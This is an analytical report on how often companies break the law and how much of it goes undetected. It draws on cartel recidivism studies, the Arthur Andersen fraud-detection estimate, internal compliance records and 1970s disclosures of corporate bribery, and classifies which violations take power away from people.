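The effect of definitions is clearest in research on cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices or divide up markets. The economist John Connor wrote in 2010 that recidivism among cartel members was common and seemed to be increasing rapidly, and he attributed this to flaws in enforcement. Barnett, Hammond and Werden replied in *Recidivism Eliminated* (2011) that the United States had eliminated it since 1999. Both sides agreed that a high rate would mean that punishing companies for one cartel often failed to keep them out of another.

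The two sides were largely counting different things. Suppose a company joins a vitamin cartel in 1990 and a food additive cartel in 1993. The authorities start to investigate the vitamin cartel in 1998, and the company confesses to both, paying one fine in 2000 and another in 2001. It has two cartel cases on its record, but it did not go back to price-fixing after being caught. If it had started a third cartel in 1999, it would have reoffended while under investigation. It would have reoffended after punishment only if it had started one after the 2000 fine.

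Marvão (2015) examined 510 cartel members that the European Commission fined between 1998 and 2014, according to FREE Policy Briefs.

| Definition | Companies | Share of the 510 |
|---|---|---|
| Fined for more than one cartel | 89 | 17% |
| Started a cartel after an investigation into another | 10 | 2% |
| Started a cartel after a fine for another | 5 | 1% |

Levenstein and Suslow's preliminary American figures for 1961 to 2013 follow a similar pattern. They found 113 companies with more than one cartel case, but only 14 that had started a cartel after an investigation into another. Five of the 14 had earlier indictments and were caught in the 1990s, and the Justice Department did not indict any of the 14 again in the 2000s.

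*Antitrust Recidivism* (2026), an article by four lawyers at the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains why so many companies have faced several cases without having reoffended. A company under investigation has strong incentives to disclose any other conspiracies it took part in at the time, since it can expect better treatment if it cooperates. One investigation can therefore lead to several prosecutions, and the later ones look like repeat offences even though the conduct overlapped in time. The lawyers conclude that true recidivism is uncommon in the United States.

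*99 Antitrust Problems*, from Hausfeld, a law firm that represents victims of cartels, takes the broader view, under which "serial collusion" is a significant problem in both Europe and the United States. It also notes that the two count repeat offenders differently. The European Commission looks back as far as 60 years and attributes a cartel to the parent company, or to the group that results from a merger. American authorities do not attribute liability in this way, so a company that the Commission treats as a repeat offender may not count as one in the United States.

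Both law firms have clients who benefit from their conclusions, but there is little dispute about the facts. The narrow definition is the right one for judging whether punishment works, and by that definition the results are encouraging. But the reoffending rates are minimum figures. A company that the Commission fined in 2013 had only a year to start a new cartel and get caught before Marvão's data ended, and a company that has been investigated once may be better at hiding its next cartel.

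The broad definition is at least as relevant to judging how acquisitive agents treat rules, because a company that fixes prices in several markets at once has offended more than once, whatever it does after the authorities step in. About one in six of the European cartel members had done this or had returned to collusion later. These companies had all been caught in a cartel, and the share among all large companies would be far lower.

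### Agreements compared with guilty pleas

If punishment does change companies, it may matter whether they have to plead guilty. A company that signs a deferred or non-prosecution agreement avoids a conviction, though it almost always accepts responsibility for what it did. According to Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime*, the company also promises not to commit further crimes, sometimes supervised by an outside monitor, and the agreement usually lasts two or three years.

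Critics consider the agreements too weak to deter anyone, while the Justice Department says they change how companies behave. *Crime and Punishment*, a study of this dispute, treats a guilty plea as the alternative to an agreement. A difference in later misconduct between companies that signed agreements and companies that pleaded guilty may not be an effect of the agreements, because prosecutors do not offer them at random.

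An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose careful companies have a 5 per cent chance of reoffending and careless ones a 25 per cent chance, whatever prosecutors do. Prosecutors give agreements to 80 careful companies and 20 careless ones, and require guilty pleas from 20 careful and 80 careless ones.

| | Careful companies that reoffend | Careless companies that reoffend | Total out of 100 |
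|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Guilty plea | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Companies that pleaded guilty would reoffend more than twice as often, even though the form of the settlement had no effect on anyone.

Justice Department policy sorts companies in roughly this way. Monaco said that, unless there were aggravating factors, prosecutors would not seek a guilty plea from a company that had reported its own misconduct, cooperated and put things right. She also said the department would disfavour repeated agreements with the same company, which pushes companies with bad records towards guilty pleas. Both rules should make agreements look more effective than they are.

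Size probably has the opposite effect. Agreements go mainly to large companies, which have more employees and more occasions to offend, so they might reoffend more often than the small companies that plead guilty, even if the agreements work. Prosecutors rarely used agreements before about 2003, and a company that signed one recently has had less time to reoffend than a company that pleaded guilty in the 1990s. A fair comparison would have to match companies on size, past record, type of offence, cooperation and length of follow-up, and even then prosecutors may know things about a company that a researcher does not.

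Repeat offences after an agreement are also hard to identify. Oberheim and colleagues describe a study by Homer and Maume (2024), who used Violation Tracker to look for violations by organisations that had signed such agreements. Homer and Maume warned that they could have missed cases listed under other company names, which would make reoffending look rarer than it is. They also had to remove duplicate penalties for the same conduct, which would have made it look more common.

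*Ethics of Deferred Prosecution Agreements for MNEs Culpable of Foreign Corruption* concludes more firmly that agreements do not foster ethical behaviour, based partly on cases of multinationals that offended again. These cases show that companies can reoffend after an agreement, but they cannot show that guilty pleas would have worked better. There are also few such cases to learn from, with 13 repeat offenders among 240 companies in bribery cases.

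## Estimates of offending that never reaches the authorities

All of these rates, of offending and reoffending alike, count only offences that somebody caught. An enforcement record therefore mixes how often companies offend with how often they get caught. If F means that a company commits a fraud in a given year,

share of companies caught = P(F) × P(caught | F)

where P(caught | F) is the detection rate, the chance that an offender gets caught. Suppose the authorities catch 4 per cent of companies in each of two industries. In one, 5 per cent of companies offend and inspectors catch four fifths of them. In the other, 40 per cent offend and inspectors catch a tenth. The two records look the same.

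Offences can also come to light without any authority acting on them. In the preliminary draft *Which Corporate Victims Get Justice?*, Admati and Buchak (2022) collected newspaper reports of harm by American corporations and checked whether legal action followed. They found some legal consequence in 55 per cent of all cases, but in 90 per cent of those where shareholders were the victims. Some of the harms may have been lawful, but a count of legal actions probably still gives too much weight to offences against shareholders and too little to those against workers and customers.

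### The fall of Arthur Andersen

To estimate the detection rate, a researcher needs a group of companies whose hidden offences came out for a reason unrelated to how much they had offended. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies. An accounting scandal at one client, the energy company Enron, broke in late 2001 and led to Andersen's collapse. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for anything Andersen had missed. So did journalists, investors and in particular short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

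Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other American companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so its clients could not have started behaving better in advance.

Turning these counts into a detection rate requires assuming that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies and that the extra scrutiny uncovered all of their fraud. The rate at which fraud surfaced among Andersen's former clients is then the true rate for all the companies. Dividing the rate at which fraud surfaced among other companies by this true rate gives the share of fraud that normally comes to light.

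The narrowest measure was fraud that an auditor exposed. There were 21 cases, and the published results imply that seven were at former Andersen clients and 14 at other companies:

7 ÷ 353 = 1.98 per cent

14 ÷ 2,404 = 0.58 per cent

0.58 ÷ 1.98 = 0.29

On this measure, auditors would normally expose 29 per cent of such frauds. Dyck and colleagues repeated the calculation for three other kinds of case. The counts below are calculated from their published totals and ratios.

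| Kind of case | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| Accounting enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

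The paper treats the first two rows as the most reliable, because a new auditor is in a good position to find problems in the accounts but not, for example, a secret price-fixing deal. Pooling these two rows gave a detection rate of 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent.

In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the detection rate of 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10 per cent (interval 7 to 14) when undetected fraud is included. For restated accounts, the same calculation raises the figure from 13.5 to 41 per cent (interval 30 to 55).

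Both figures include frauds that had begun in earlier years. The securities frauds that came to light had lasted about two years on average, so the share of companies starting one in any one year was closer to 5 per cent.

### How far the Andersen estimate can be trusted

Andersen's clients were similar in size to other large companies, but more of them were utilities and fewer were banks. They had not been noticeably more fraudulent in the three years before the collapse. About 7.0 per cent of them were involved in a securities fraud that came to light, against 8.5 per cent of other companies. More of them later restated their accounts (16.4 against 13.7 per cent), but the difference could be due to chance.

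Dyck and colleagues also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. The gap in restatements disappeared, as expected. The ratio for shareholder lawsuits was 0.63, which with only 53 cases is statistically compatible with no difference between the groups, but is also not far from the original 0.47. The check is therefore more reassuring about restatements than about lawsuits.

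Seven cases are also too few to give a reliable percentage. Leaving out communications and transport companies doubled the detection rate for fraud exposed by auditors, from 29 to 59 per cent, but raised the rate for restatements only from 34 to 36 per cent. The estimate of one third therefore depends mainly on restatements, many of which may not have been frauds.

The assumption that the new scrutiny found all the fraud is surely false. According to one estimate that Dyck and colleagues cite, about a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who took the account to another firm. If the scrutiny uncovered only 80 per cent of the fraud, the normal detection rate would be about 27 per cent instead of 33, and the share of companies committing securities fraud would be about 13 per cent instead of 10. Other companies probably also faced closer scrutiny after Enron, which would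 make hidden fraud look rarer than it was. For these reasons, Dyck and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound.

The estimate could be too high for a different reason. A nervous new auditor might insist on restating debatable accounts that a calmer one would pass, and lawyers might be quicker to sue a company that had used Andersen. The method would wrongly count these harsher judgements of the same conduct as hidden fraud coming to light. The 10 per cent figure also combines lawsuits with a detection rate from accounting cases. Using the detection rate for lawsuits, 47 per cent, gives about 7 per cent.

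The study also does not establish that the alleged frauds were frauds. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show intent, because the companies settled out of court. To screen out frivolous claims, they relied on suits that had settled for at least $3 million. Some of these suits concerned a failure to tell shareholders about a different offence. When prosecutors charged the auction house Sotheby's with price-fixing, for example, its shareholders sued because the company had not disclosed how much of its revenue depended on the scheme. The restatements are even weaker evidence, and Dyck and colleagues decline to conclude that 41 per cent of large companies commit severe misreporting each year.

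A reasonable estimate is that about one large company in ten commits securities fraud that could support a substantial lawsuit, but this figure comes from an unusually scandalous period. The share, estimated by the same method, fell from nearly 15 per cent in 2000 and 2001 to 7 per cent by 2004.

### Higher estimates from statistical models

Newer estimates are mostly higher. In *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2020) trained statistical models on past enforcement actions and used them to predict which other companies were misrepresenting their finances. In a 2023 version, they estimated that 22.3 per cent of listed companies were doing so in an average year, and that 7.2 per cent started each year. Regulators eventually sanction only 3.5 per cent of the companies that start.

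That is far below one third, but the two studies use different definitions of getting caught. A company can restate its accounts or settle with its shareholders without any regulator imposing a penalty. Alawadhi and colleagues also included smaller listed companies. Their models were trained on offenders that regulators chose to pursue, so an honest company that resembles those offenders wrongly adds to the estimate.

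*Consequences of Misreporting* (Celentano, Choi and Coyle, 2026) models companies that inflate their profits to raise money on better terms. Fitted to American data from 2003 to 2019, the model gives a misreporting company an estimated 2.1 per cent chance of being caught in any year. About 0.8 per cent of all companies are caught in an average year. Dividing 0.8 by 2.1 implies that about 38 per cent of companies not already under scrutiny are misreporting at any time.

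This last figure is of little use for judging how scrupulous companies are, because the model assumes they have no scruples and inflate their profits whenever doing so raises the value of the firm. Such a model tends to predict a lot of misreporting, so it can match the small number of companies actually caught only if the detection rate is low. If many real managers refuse to cheat even when it would pay, there is less misreporting than the model implies and the authorities catch a larger share of it.

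### Internal records at three multinationals

Financial fraud is easier to study than most offences because companies publish their accounts. Some of the best evidence on bribery and pollution comes from inside companies. *The frequency of corporate misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) uses confidential records from three multinationals averaging about 96,000 employees. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* gives Soltes's counts for 2017, which include only violations that the companies' own investigations substantiated.

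| Kind of violation | Average per company |
|---|---|
| Bribery | 18 |
| Fraud in accounting or financial reporting | 16 |
| Other, such as pollution or abuse of workers' rights | 94 |
| Total | 128 |

Violation Tracker recorded an average of two violations per company for the same year, one sixty-fourth as many. None of the three companies appeared in that year's records of Justice Department cases, Securities and Exchange Commission cases or securities fraud suits.

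Three companies that agreed to share their files are not a representative sample, so Soltes compared them with figures from NAVEX, the largest provider of hotlines for reporting misconduct. Across 5,779 companies, NAVEX recorded 1.4 reports per 100 employees. About 18.5 per cent of the reports alleged corporate misconduct such as fraud, bribery or pollution, and companies substantiated half of all the allegations they received. For a company of 96,000 people, that gives

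96,000 × 0.014 × 0.185 × 0.5 ≈ 124

violations a year, very close to 128. The agreement is partly luck, since hotlines miss cases that reach investigators through managers, but it makes it unlikely that the three companies were freakishly bad.

The counts are based on investigators' conclusions rather than court findings, and they do not distinguish a small bribe to a customs clerk from a large one to a minister. A company that looks harder for misconduct will also find more of it, so a high internal count can be a sign of good controls.

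Soltes mainly argues that researchers cannot use public enforcement records to tell which companies offend, because the records show only the conduct that the authorities detected and punished. A researcher using the Justice Department's records for 2017 would have classed all three companies in Soltes's study as non-offenders. This is a serious problem for studies of the traits that distinguish offenders from other companies, because many of the other companies may be offenders that nobody caught.

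### Employees' acts and company policy

Soltes's figures work out to about one substantiated violation a year for every 750 employees. If that rate held for companies of every size and violations were independent, a company's chance of having at least one in a year would depend almost entirely on its size.

| Employees | Expected violations a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 12% |
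| 1,000 | 1.3 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 13 | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 133 | practically certain |

Even if employees offended at a hundredth of this rate, a company with 100,000 of them would still have a 74 per cent chance of at least one violation a year. A town of that size has some crime even if it is well governed. Like a single fine in Violation Tracker, one offence in a very large company is weak evidence about the company itself, so researchers need a way to distinguish an employee's act from company policy.

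American law does not make this separation when deciding whether a company is guilty. Lund and Sarin's *Corporate Crime and Punishment* explains that a company is criminally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, however, the fine depends partly on the company's own conduct. It is heavier if the company took part in the crime or tolerated it, had offended before, violated an order or obstructed justice, and can be lighter if the company cooperated or had an effective compliance programme. These tests would be useful to researchers too, but a bare list of penalties does not contain the facts needed to apply them.

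Many offences fall between the act of a rogue employee and a deliberate company policy. Lund and Sarin describe an argument by the legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman that employees will break the law to raise profits if they are unlikely to get caught, because higher profits bring them better pay, promotion and job security. Managers can also set sales targets that nobody could meet honestly, then avoid asking how the staff met them. Such cases should count against the company when we judge acquisitive agents, because its pursuit of money led to the offence even though no one ordered it.

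Soltes notes that company leaders often choose not to report offences to regulators. Even if a salesman paid a bribe on his own initiative, the decision not to report it is the company's, whether or not staying silent is legal.

Financial fraud raises the opposite problem, because the people at the top may be acting against the company. Dyck and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, put the cost of a fraud at 25 per cent of a company's market value if it comes out and about 11 per cent if it does not. Managers who own few shares might still gain from it. Celentano and colleagues, however, estimate that preventing all misreporting would lower the value of companies to their shareholders by 3.1 per cent, because overstating profits lets companies raise money more cheaply at investors' expense. If Dyck and colleagues are closer to the truth, much securities fraud is executives enriching themselves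 at the company's expense, and it is weak evidence of how companies pursue resources.

*Measuring Misreporting Incentives and Severity* (Cao, Jia and Zeng, 2025) separates misreporting by top executives seeking personal wealth, misreporting under pressure from the capital market, and misreporting by poorly supervised subordinates. Misreporting under market pressure is the clearest case of a company breaking rules for its own ends. A rate that covered only such cases would be lower than 10 per cent, but none of these estimates of hidden fraud is broken down this way.

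### Complaints and tips as a measure of the trend

Lund and Sarin wanted to know whether corporate crime was rising. They distrusted enforcement records because a rise in prosecutions might only mean that prosecutors had become tougher, so they used three kinds of report as indirect measures of crime.

| Proxy | Who reports | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports naming insiders | Banks and other financial institutions, which must report suspected crimes | Steep rise from 2012 to 2019 at every agency that receives them |
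| Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Customers of financial companies | Rise from late 2014 to mid-2019 for every product except mortgages |
| Whistleblower tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Mostly employees | Rise in nearly every year from 2011 to 2018 |

All three could have risen without any increase in crime. Banks came under more pressure to report after the 2008 financial crisis. The consumer bureau and the whistleblower programme both began work in 2011, and people take time to learn about new programmes. Whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money the Commission recovers in cases worth more than $1 million, and stories of large awards probably attracted more tips.

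Lund and Sarin acknowledge all this but doubt that it explains the whole rise. Mortgage complaints fell after July 2016 while others increased, which would be odd if growing awareness of the bureau were the only cause. Complaints that ended with the company paying money or offering another remedy also rose. Some jumps match known misconduct. Credit card complaints about Wells Fargo nearly doubled in late 2016, when news broke that its staff had opened accounts without customers' permission.

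These points show that the proxies respond to misconduct at least sometimes, but not how much of the long rise came from misconduct. The Wells Fargo jump could be partly a reaction to the news, since customers who read about the scandal had a reason to check their accounts. An insider whom a bank reports as a suspect may be stealing from the bank, which is embezzlement rather than corporate crime. The three proxies are also largely confined to finance, so even a real rise in misconduct there would not establish a trend for manufacturers or retailers.

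Lund and Sarin also found that the number of listed companies prosecutors had charged more than once rose steeply between 2001 and 2018. The repeat offenders were much larger than the others but paid smaller fines relative to their size. This evidence comes from enforcement records, so Lund and Sarin's own objection to such records applies to it.

Their main recommendation was that the government should measure corporate crime the way it measures other crime. *Building Better Compliance*, a published response to their article, supports the call for better data.

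### More offenders, or more offences by the same companies

Hidden offences could belong mostly to companies that already have records, or to companies that look clean. If each offence has an independent chance d of coming to light, a company with n offences keeps a clean record with probability

(1 − d)^n

The table compares a detection rate of 1 in 3, as in the Andersen study, with a rate of 1 in 64, which is the ratio of Violation Tracker's count to the internal count at the companies Soltes studied. The 1 in 64 rate is only a rough guide, because the two sources may not have counted the same events.

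| Offences | Chance of a clean record if 1 in 3 comes to light | Chance if 1 in 64 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 98% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 50 | practically none | 45% |
| 128 | practically none | 13% |

If a third of offences are detected, persistent offenders nearly always end up with a record, so most offenders with clean records are occasional ones. But a company that commits 50 offences has almost an even chance of keeping a clean record if only 1 in 64 is detected.

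In an average year, most large companies are not committing serious securities fraud, even when undetected fraud is included. If the 10 per cent estimate is right, about 7 per cent are committing a fraud that goes undetected, on top of the 3 per cent whose fraud comes out. Only 15 of Andersen's 353 former clients faced a fraud suit of the kind the researchers counted, despite the unusual scrutiny that followed Andersen's collapse.

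Over longer periods, the share of companies that have offended again depends on whether the same ones keep offending. If they do, the share stays at 10 per cent. If a random tenth of all companies began offending every two years, it would reach 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, after eight years. Nearly every large company almost certainly has some of the everyday violations in Soltes's data.

Hidden offending may also be more common at companies that attract less attention. Dyck and colleagues estimated that 29 per cent of securities fraud at smaller listed companies led to a lawsuit, compared with 47 per cent at large ones. For restatements and enforcement actions, the estimates were slightly higher at smaller companies, so the evidence on company size is mixed.

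Iwata, Laurmaa and Hisano (2026), in *No Data Is Not No Risk*, examined a commercial database of incidents at nearly 300,000 companies worldwide. Only about a third had any recorded incident since 2007, although nearly 8 per cent had one in 2024 alone. If incidents had struck companies at random at that rate every year, more than three quarters would have had one. The recorded incidents are therefore concentrated, but this may partly reflect uneven coverage, which varied by company size, country and industry. Iwata and colleagues had some success in predicting which companies without a record would have an incident in 2025, partly from their ownership ties to other companies. Hidden offending may therefore cluster in corporate groups with known offenders, though reporters may also watch those groups more closely. Two of the three researchers work for RepRisk, the company that sells the data.

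Waiting for hidden offences to surface will not show how many there are. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) found that only 2.2 per cent of the fraud cases in its data had stayed hidden for more than eight years, and treated companies with no detected fraud for eight years as honest. But that figure leaves out frauds that are never caught, which may be the majority if Dyck and colleagues are right.

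Tax authorities could get better evidence by inspecting a random sample of companies, or by reinspecting some that had passed. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for finding hidden fraud among Greek energy companies. The tax authority had already reinspected two of the six companies that the model ranked highest, and had found both in breach. This is some evidence that the ranking works, but the paper also shows that such a model can rank companies well and still leave the number of missed offenders very uncertain.

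Some offences leave traces that anyone can check at every company. A share option lets an executive buy shares at the price on the day of the grant, so falsely dating the grant to a day when the price was lower creates an instant profit. The finance professor Erik Lie exposed this practice in 2005 and recalls in *Twenty years ago, my research exposed one of the biggest corporate scandals* (2025) that more than 100 public companies were implicated. Dyck and colleagues cite a later study that found suspiciously lucky grant dates at 12 per cent of companies from 1996 to 2005, when hardly anyone was looking for them.

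Researchers can also ask executives directly, provided nobody can trace the answers. In a list experiment, some people see a list of harmless statements and others see the same list with an incriminating one added. Each person says only how many are true, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share for whom the added statement is true. *Measuring the Prevalence of Earnings Manipulations* (Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg, 2025) used this method and an ordinary survey with nearly a thousand executives of listed companies. A list experiment can show how many companies manipulate their earnings, but not which ones, so it cannot link hidden offending to past records.

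The Andersen episode could provide that link. Researchers know which former clients turned out to have hidden frauds, and could check whether those companies already had more enforcement actions against them than the other clients did. If so, known offenders commit most hidden fraud; if not, it is spread among companies that had looked clean.

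## Which recorded offences take power away from people

Only some recorded offences, such as bribing an official, are direct evidence that acquisitive agents take control away from people. When a company bribes an official to award it a contract, the citizens the official was supposed to be choosing for lose that choice, and they usually never find out. A count of offences gives mislabelling a product the same weight, but someone who buys the product can still complain, sue or choose another brand next time.

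### Four kinds of violation that pass a plain test

An offence takes power away from people, in the sense that matters here, if the company gains because someone has lost the ability to decide, refuse or resist. The extreme case would be a company that had strikers beaten or killed. Selling a car with faulty brakes doesn't count, even though it can kill the driver and so end their ability to decide anything, because the manufacturer gains from saving money on brakes and not from the death.

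Clinard and Yeager's count of federal actions in 1975 and 1976 is detailed enough for this test. They grouped violations by kind of law, so the sorting below is this report's own. The table covers all 582 parent companies, not only the manufacturers, and the 1,860 violations in cases that agencies began in those two years. Four kinds of violation meet the test, and the last two rows are included for comparison.

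| Kind of violation | Violations | Share of all violations | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair labour practices | 190 | 10.2% | 71 |
| Price-fixing and similar combinations | 52 | 2.8% | 47 |
| Illegal payments | 14 | 0.8% | 12 |
| Monopolisation | 3 | 0.2% | 3 |
| *Hazardous products* | *389* | *20.9%* | *90* |
| *Oil and chemical spills* | *275* | *14.8%* | *55* |

"Unfair labour practices" is the American legal term for interfering with workers' right to organise and bargain. In 68 of the 190 violations, the company had threatened, coerced or bribed employees over union activity. In another 46, it had sacked them, cut their pay or imposed some other economic penalty. In most of the rest, it had acted against the union itself or interfered with its communications inside the plant. These acts clearly take power away from workers, because a worker who fears dismissal is less able to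 refuse the employer's terms.

Price-fixing takes power away from customers in a different way. They can still shop around, but every seller charges the price the cartel agreed. Of the 52 combinations, 27 were price-fixing, and the others included illegal mergers between competitors and directors who sat on the boards of rival firms.

The four kinds together account for 259 violations, or 14 per cent of the total. Hazardous products and spills together account for more than two and a half times as many. The share of companies responsible for the four kinds is somewhere between 12 and 23 per cent, because the published table does not show how many companies had violations of more than one kind. The lower figure assumes that the 71 companies with unfair labour practices also committed all the violations of the other three kinds. The higher figure, 133 companies, assumes that no company appears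 twice.

The authorities seem to have taken some of these offences more seriously than most. Of 118 trade cases against manufacturers that ended in a sanction, 25 were criminal, a far larger share than Simpson found in later decades. All but one of those 25 concerned arrangements between competitors. Across all the study's cases against manufacturers, courts convicted an executive in only 21, and 19 of those were for price-fixing or bid-rigging. The penalties were still light. Companies' criminal fines for these arrangements averaged $48,182, and the nine executives who went to jail served an average of six days.

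Nearly three quarters of the 259 violations were unfair labour practices, so the result depends heavily on them. The true number of these was probably higher, since the researchers could not obtain many labour cases. The loss of power was usually local and partial, though. A worker whose boss threatened her over the union could still vote, look for another job or complain to the National Labor Relations Board, and in most of these cases somebody evidently did complain. Complete disempowerment would be hard to find in these records, because a company that had left nobody able to resist would probably not appear in them.

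### Stricter and looser versions of the test

A stricter test would count only interference with the decisions of public bodies, since bullying a workforce or overcharging for cardboard boxes is arguably very different from taking control of a society. That leaves 17 violations, made up of 14 illegal payments and three attempts to obstruct the National Labor Relations Board. Even that count is probably too high, because the category of illegal payments also included payments to retailers and wholesalers.

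A looser test could add discrimination, since an employer who won't hire or promote people because of their race or sex limits what they can do with their lives. It could also add refusing to give agencies information and disobeying official orders, because both weaken the public's means of resisting a company. A still looser test could add mislabelling and misleading advertising, since buyers who don't know what they are getting haven't really decided to buy it, and the seller profits from this.

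| Version of the test | Violations | Share of all violations | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with public bodies only | 17 | 1% | 12 to 15 (2–3%) |
| The plain test | 259 | 14% | 71 to 133 (12–23%) |
| Adding discrimination and defiance of agencies | 429 | 23% | 123 to 228 (21–39%) |
| Adding mislabelling and misleading advertising too | 585 | 31% | 123 to 296 (21–51%) |

(The minimum of 123 companies comes from the labour figures. Of the 138 companies with any labour violation, at most 15 could have had only safety or wage violations, so at least 123 had an unfair labour practice or a discrimination case.)

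The additions are weaker cases than the original four. Much of what the study recorded as refusing information was only poor record-keeping. Mislabelling deprives buyers of one informed purchase but leaves them free to buy elsewhere next time, so it is closer to cheating than to control. Discrimination is the hardest to leave out because it certainly limits people's choices, but the employer seldom gains from limiting them.

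The share of violations that took power from people therefore ranges from 1 to 31 per cent depending on the test, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used. Under every test, at least two thirds of the recorded violations harmed or cheated people, or broke a rule, without taking power from anyone in the relevant sense.

### What companies admitted paying for in the 1970s

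The count of 14 illegal payments is almost certainly far too low. In 1973 the Watergate special prosecutor charged several companies with using corporate money for illegal political contributions. The Securities and Exchange Commission investigated how the companies had hidden the money from investors and found falsified accounts and secret funds, some of which had paid for favours from foreign officials.

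By May 1976 the SEC had brought 14 cases and had asked other companies to investigate themselves and report what they found. Its report to the Senate, *Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices* (1976), analyses disclosures by 95 companies, 89 of which had disclosed outside any enforcement case. At a 1977 hearing of the House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Finance, the chairman, Bob Eckhardt, put the number of companies that had made disclosures since 1974 at about 200.

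According to Clinard and Yeager, 136 of the Fortune 500 (27 per cent) had disclosed questionable or illegal payments by August 1976, and 32 of these had paid more than $1 million each abroad. IBM, by contrast, had sales in the billions but could find only $53,000 of improper payments in seven years.

Of the 95 companies in the Senate report, 54 disclosed payments to foreign officials, 26 disclosed domestic political contributions and 17 disclosed foreign political contributions. Twenty-nine disclosed unusual commissions to foreign sales agents, and the SEC thought the agents had often passed part of this money to officials. Some of the 95 companies had only announced an investigation or restated a policy against bribery, so not all of them were wrongdoers. But 46 reported that at least one member of management had known of the questionable activities, approved them or taken part.

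The SEC sorted payments to officials and politicians by purpose, and the four purposes fare differently under the plain test:

- Some companies paid for special treatment under tax or other laws. This passes, because the payment replaces the official's judgement on behalf of the public.
- Some paid to win or keep government contracts, which passes for the same reason.
- Some made small "facilitating" payments to get minor officials to do what their jobs already required, such as clearing goods through customs. Most of these fail, since the official had no proper choice to sell.
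- Some gave money to politicians or parties. These are the hardest to judge. Most of the companies that volunteered foreign contributions described them as legal where they were made, and a contribution may buy a decision, a hearing or nothing.

In some cases the company was the weaker party. Elmer Staats, the head of Congress's audit office, listed extortion by corrupt officials among the usual reasons companies paid in *A Review of Actions Being Taken in the United States* (1977). A company that pays because an official threatens to close its factory has lost some of its own power, although a company might also describe an ordinary bribe as extortion.

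The SEC alleged that a foreign subsidiary of the General Tire and Rubber Company had kept a secret fund and used it, along with payments by five other big tyre companies, to try to get a foreign government to approve a price increase. General Tire settled the case without admitting or denying the allegation. If it was true, the companies were trying to buy a decision that the government was supposed to make on behalf of everyone who bought tyres.

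This kind of influence was not secure, however. One government cited an oil company's payments in another country as a ground for seizing its property. The influence also doesn't seem to have been essential to business, since 19 companies said stopping the practices would have no material effect on their revenue or operations. They had a reason to reassure investors, but if they were right, they had been corrupting officials for gains they could easily do without. Four companies said they would continue some of the payments.

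### Why a voluntary programme found more than prosecutors had

American law did not forbid bribing a foreign official until the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. Before then, a company broke the law by hiding the payment from investors or the tax authorities, so Clinard and Yeager counted only foreign payments that companies had failed to disclose.

Illegal corporate contributions at home could already be prosecuted, but it was hard to convict the politicians who took the money. The prosecutor had to show that the recipient knew the money came from a company or was reckless about its source. Leon Jaworski, one of the Watergate special prosecutors, found this virtually impossible because companies typically delivered the money as a gift from the recipient's "friends" at the firm. Clinard and Yeager report that more than 300 companies were involved in illegal contributions. Seventeen pleaded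 guilty, and most of their fines were $5,000 or less.

Outsiders also had little chance of finding the evidence. Companies moved the money through sales agents, dummy companies and secret bank accounts, often with false entries in their books, and an official who had taken a bribe was not going to report it. The voluntary programme addressed this by having companies search their own records. The SEC asked for an investigation covering at least five years, conducted by people who had not been involved, who would preferably report to outside directors and have help from the company's auditors.

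Companies had reasons to agree. Coming forward made an enforcement case less likely, though it did not guarantee immunity, and the Commission generally let companies describe the payments without naming the recipients. Staying silent was becoming riskier because about 25 further investigations were under way and auditors were asking more questions. The staff of a House subcommittee complained that the programme let companies disclose too little. They may have been right, but fewer companies would probably have come forward if the Commission had demanded names.

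In Clinard and Yeager's enforcement count, 12 of 582 companies (about 2 per cent) had made illegal payments, while 27 per cent of the Fortune 500 had disclosed questionable payments. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the disclosures covered more years and included some lawful payments. But the gap is so wide that any estimate of disempowering offences based on enforcement alone must be too low. If all the disclosures counted, more than a quarter of the largest industrial companies would have had an offence that passes the plain test, even without labour or antitrust cases.

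Fortune's survey of serious crimes supports the same conclusion. Three of the five crimes it covered (bribery, illegal political contributions and criminal antitrust violations) pass the plain test. Fortune counted 117 offenders across all five crimes, fewer than the 136 companies in the Fortune 500 alone that had disclosed payments. Most companies that disclosed payments evidently had no conviction or settlement for the magazine to count.

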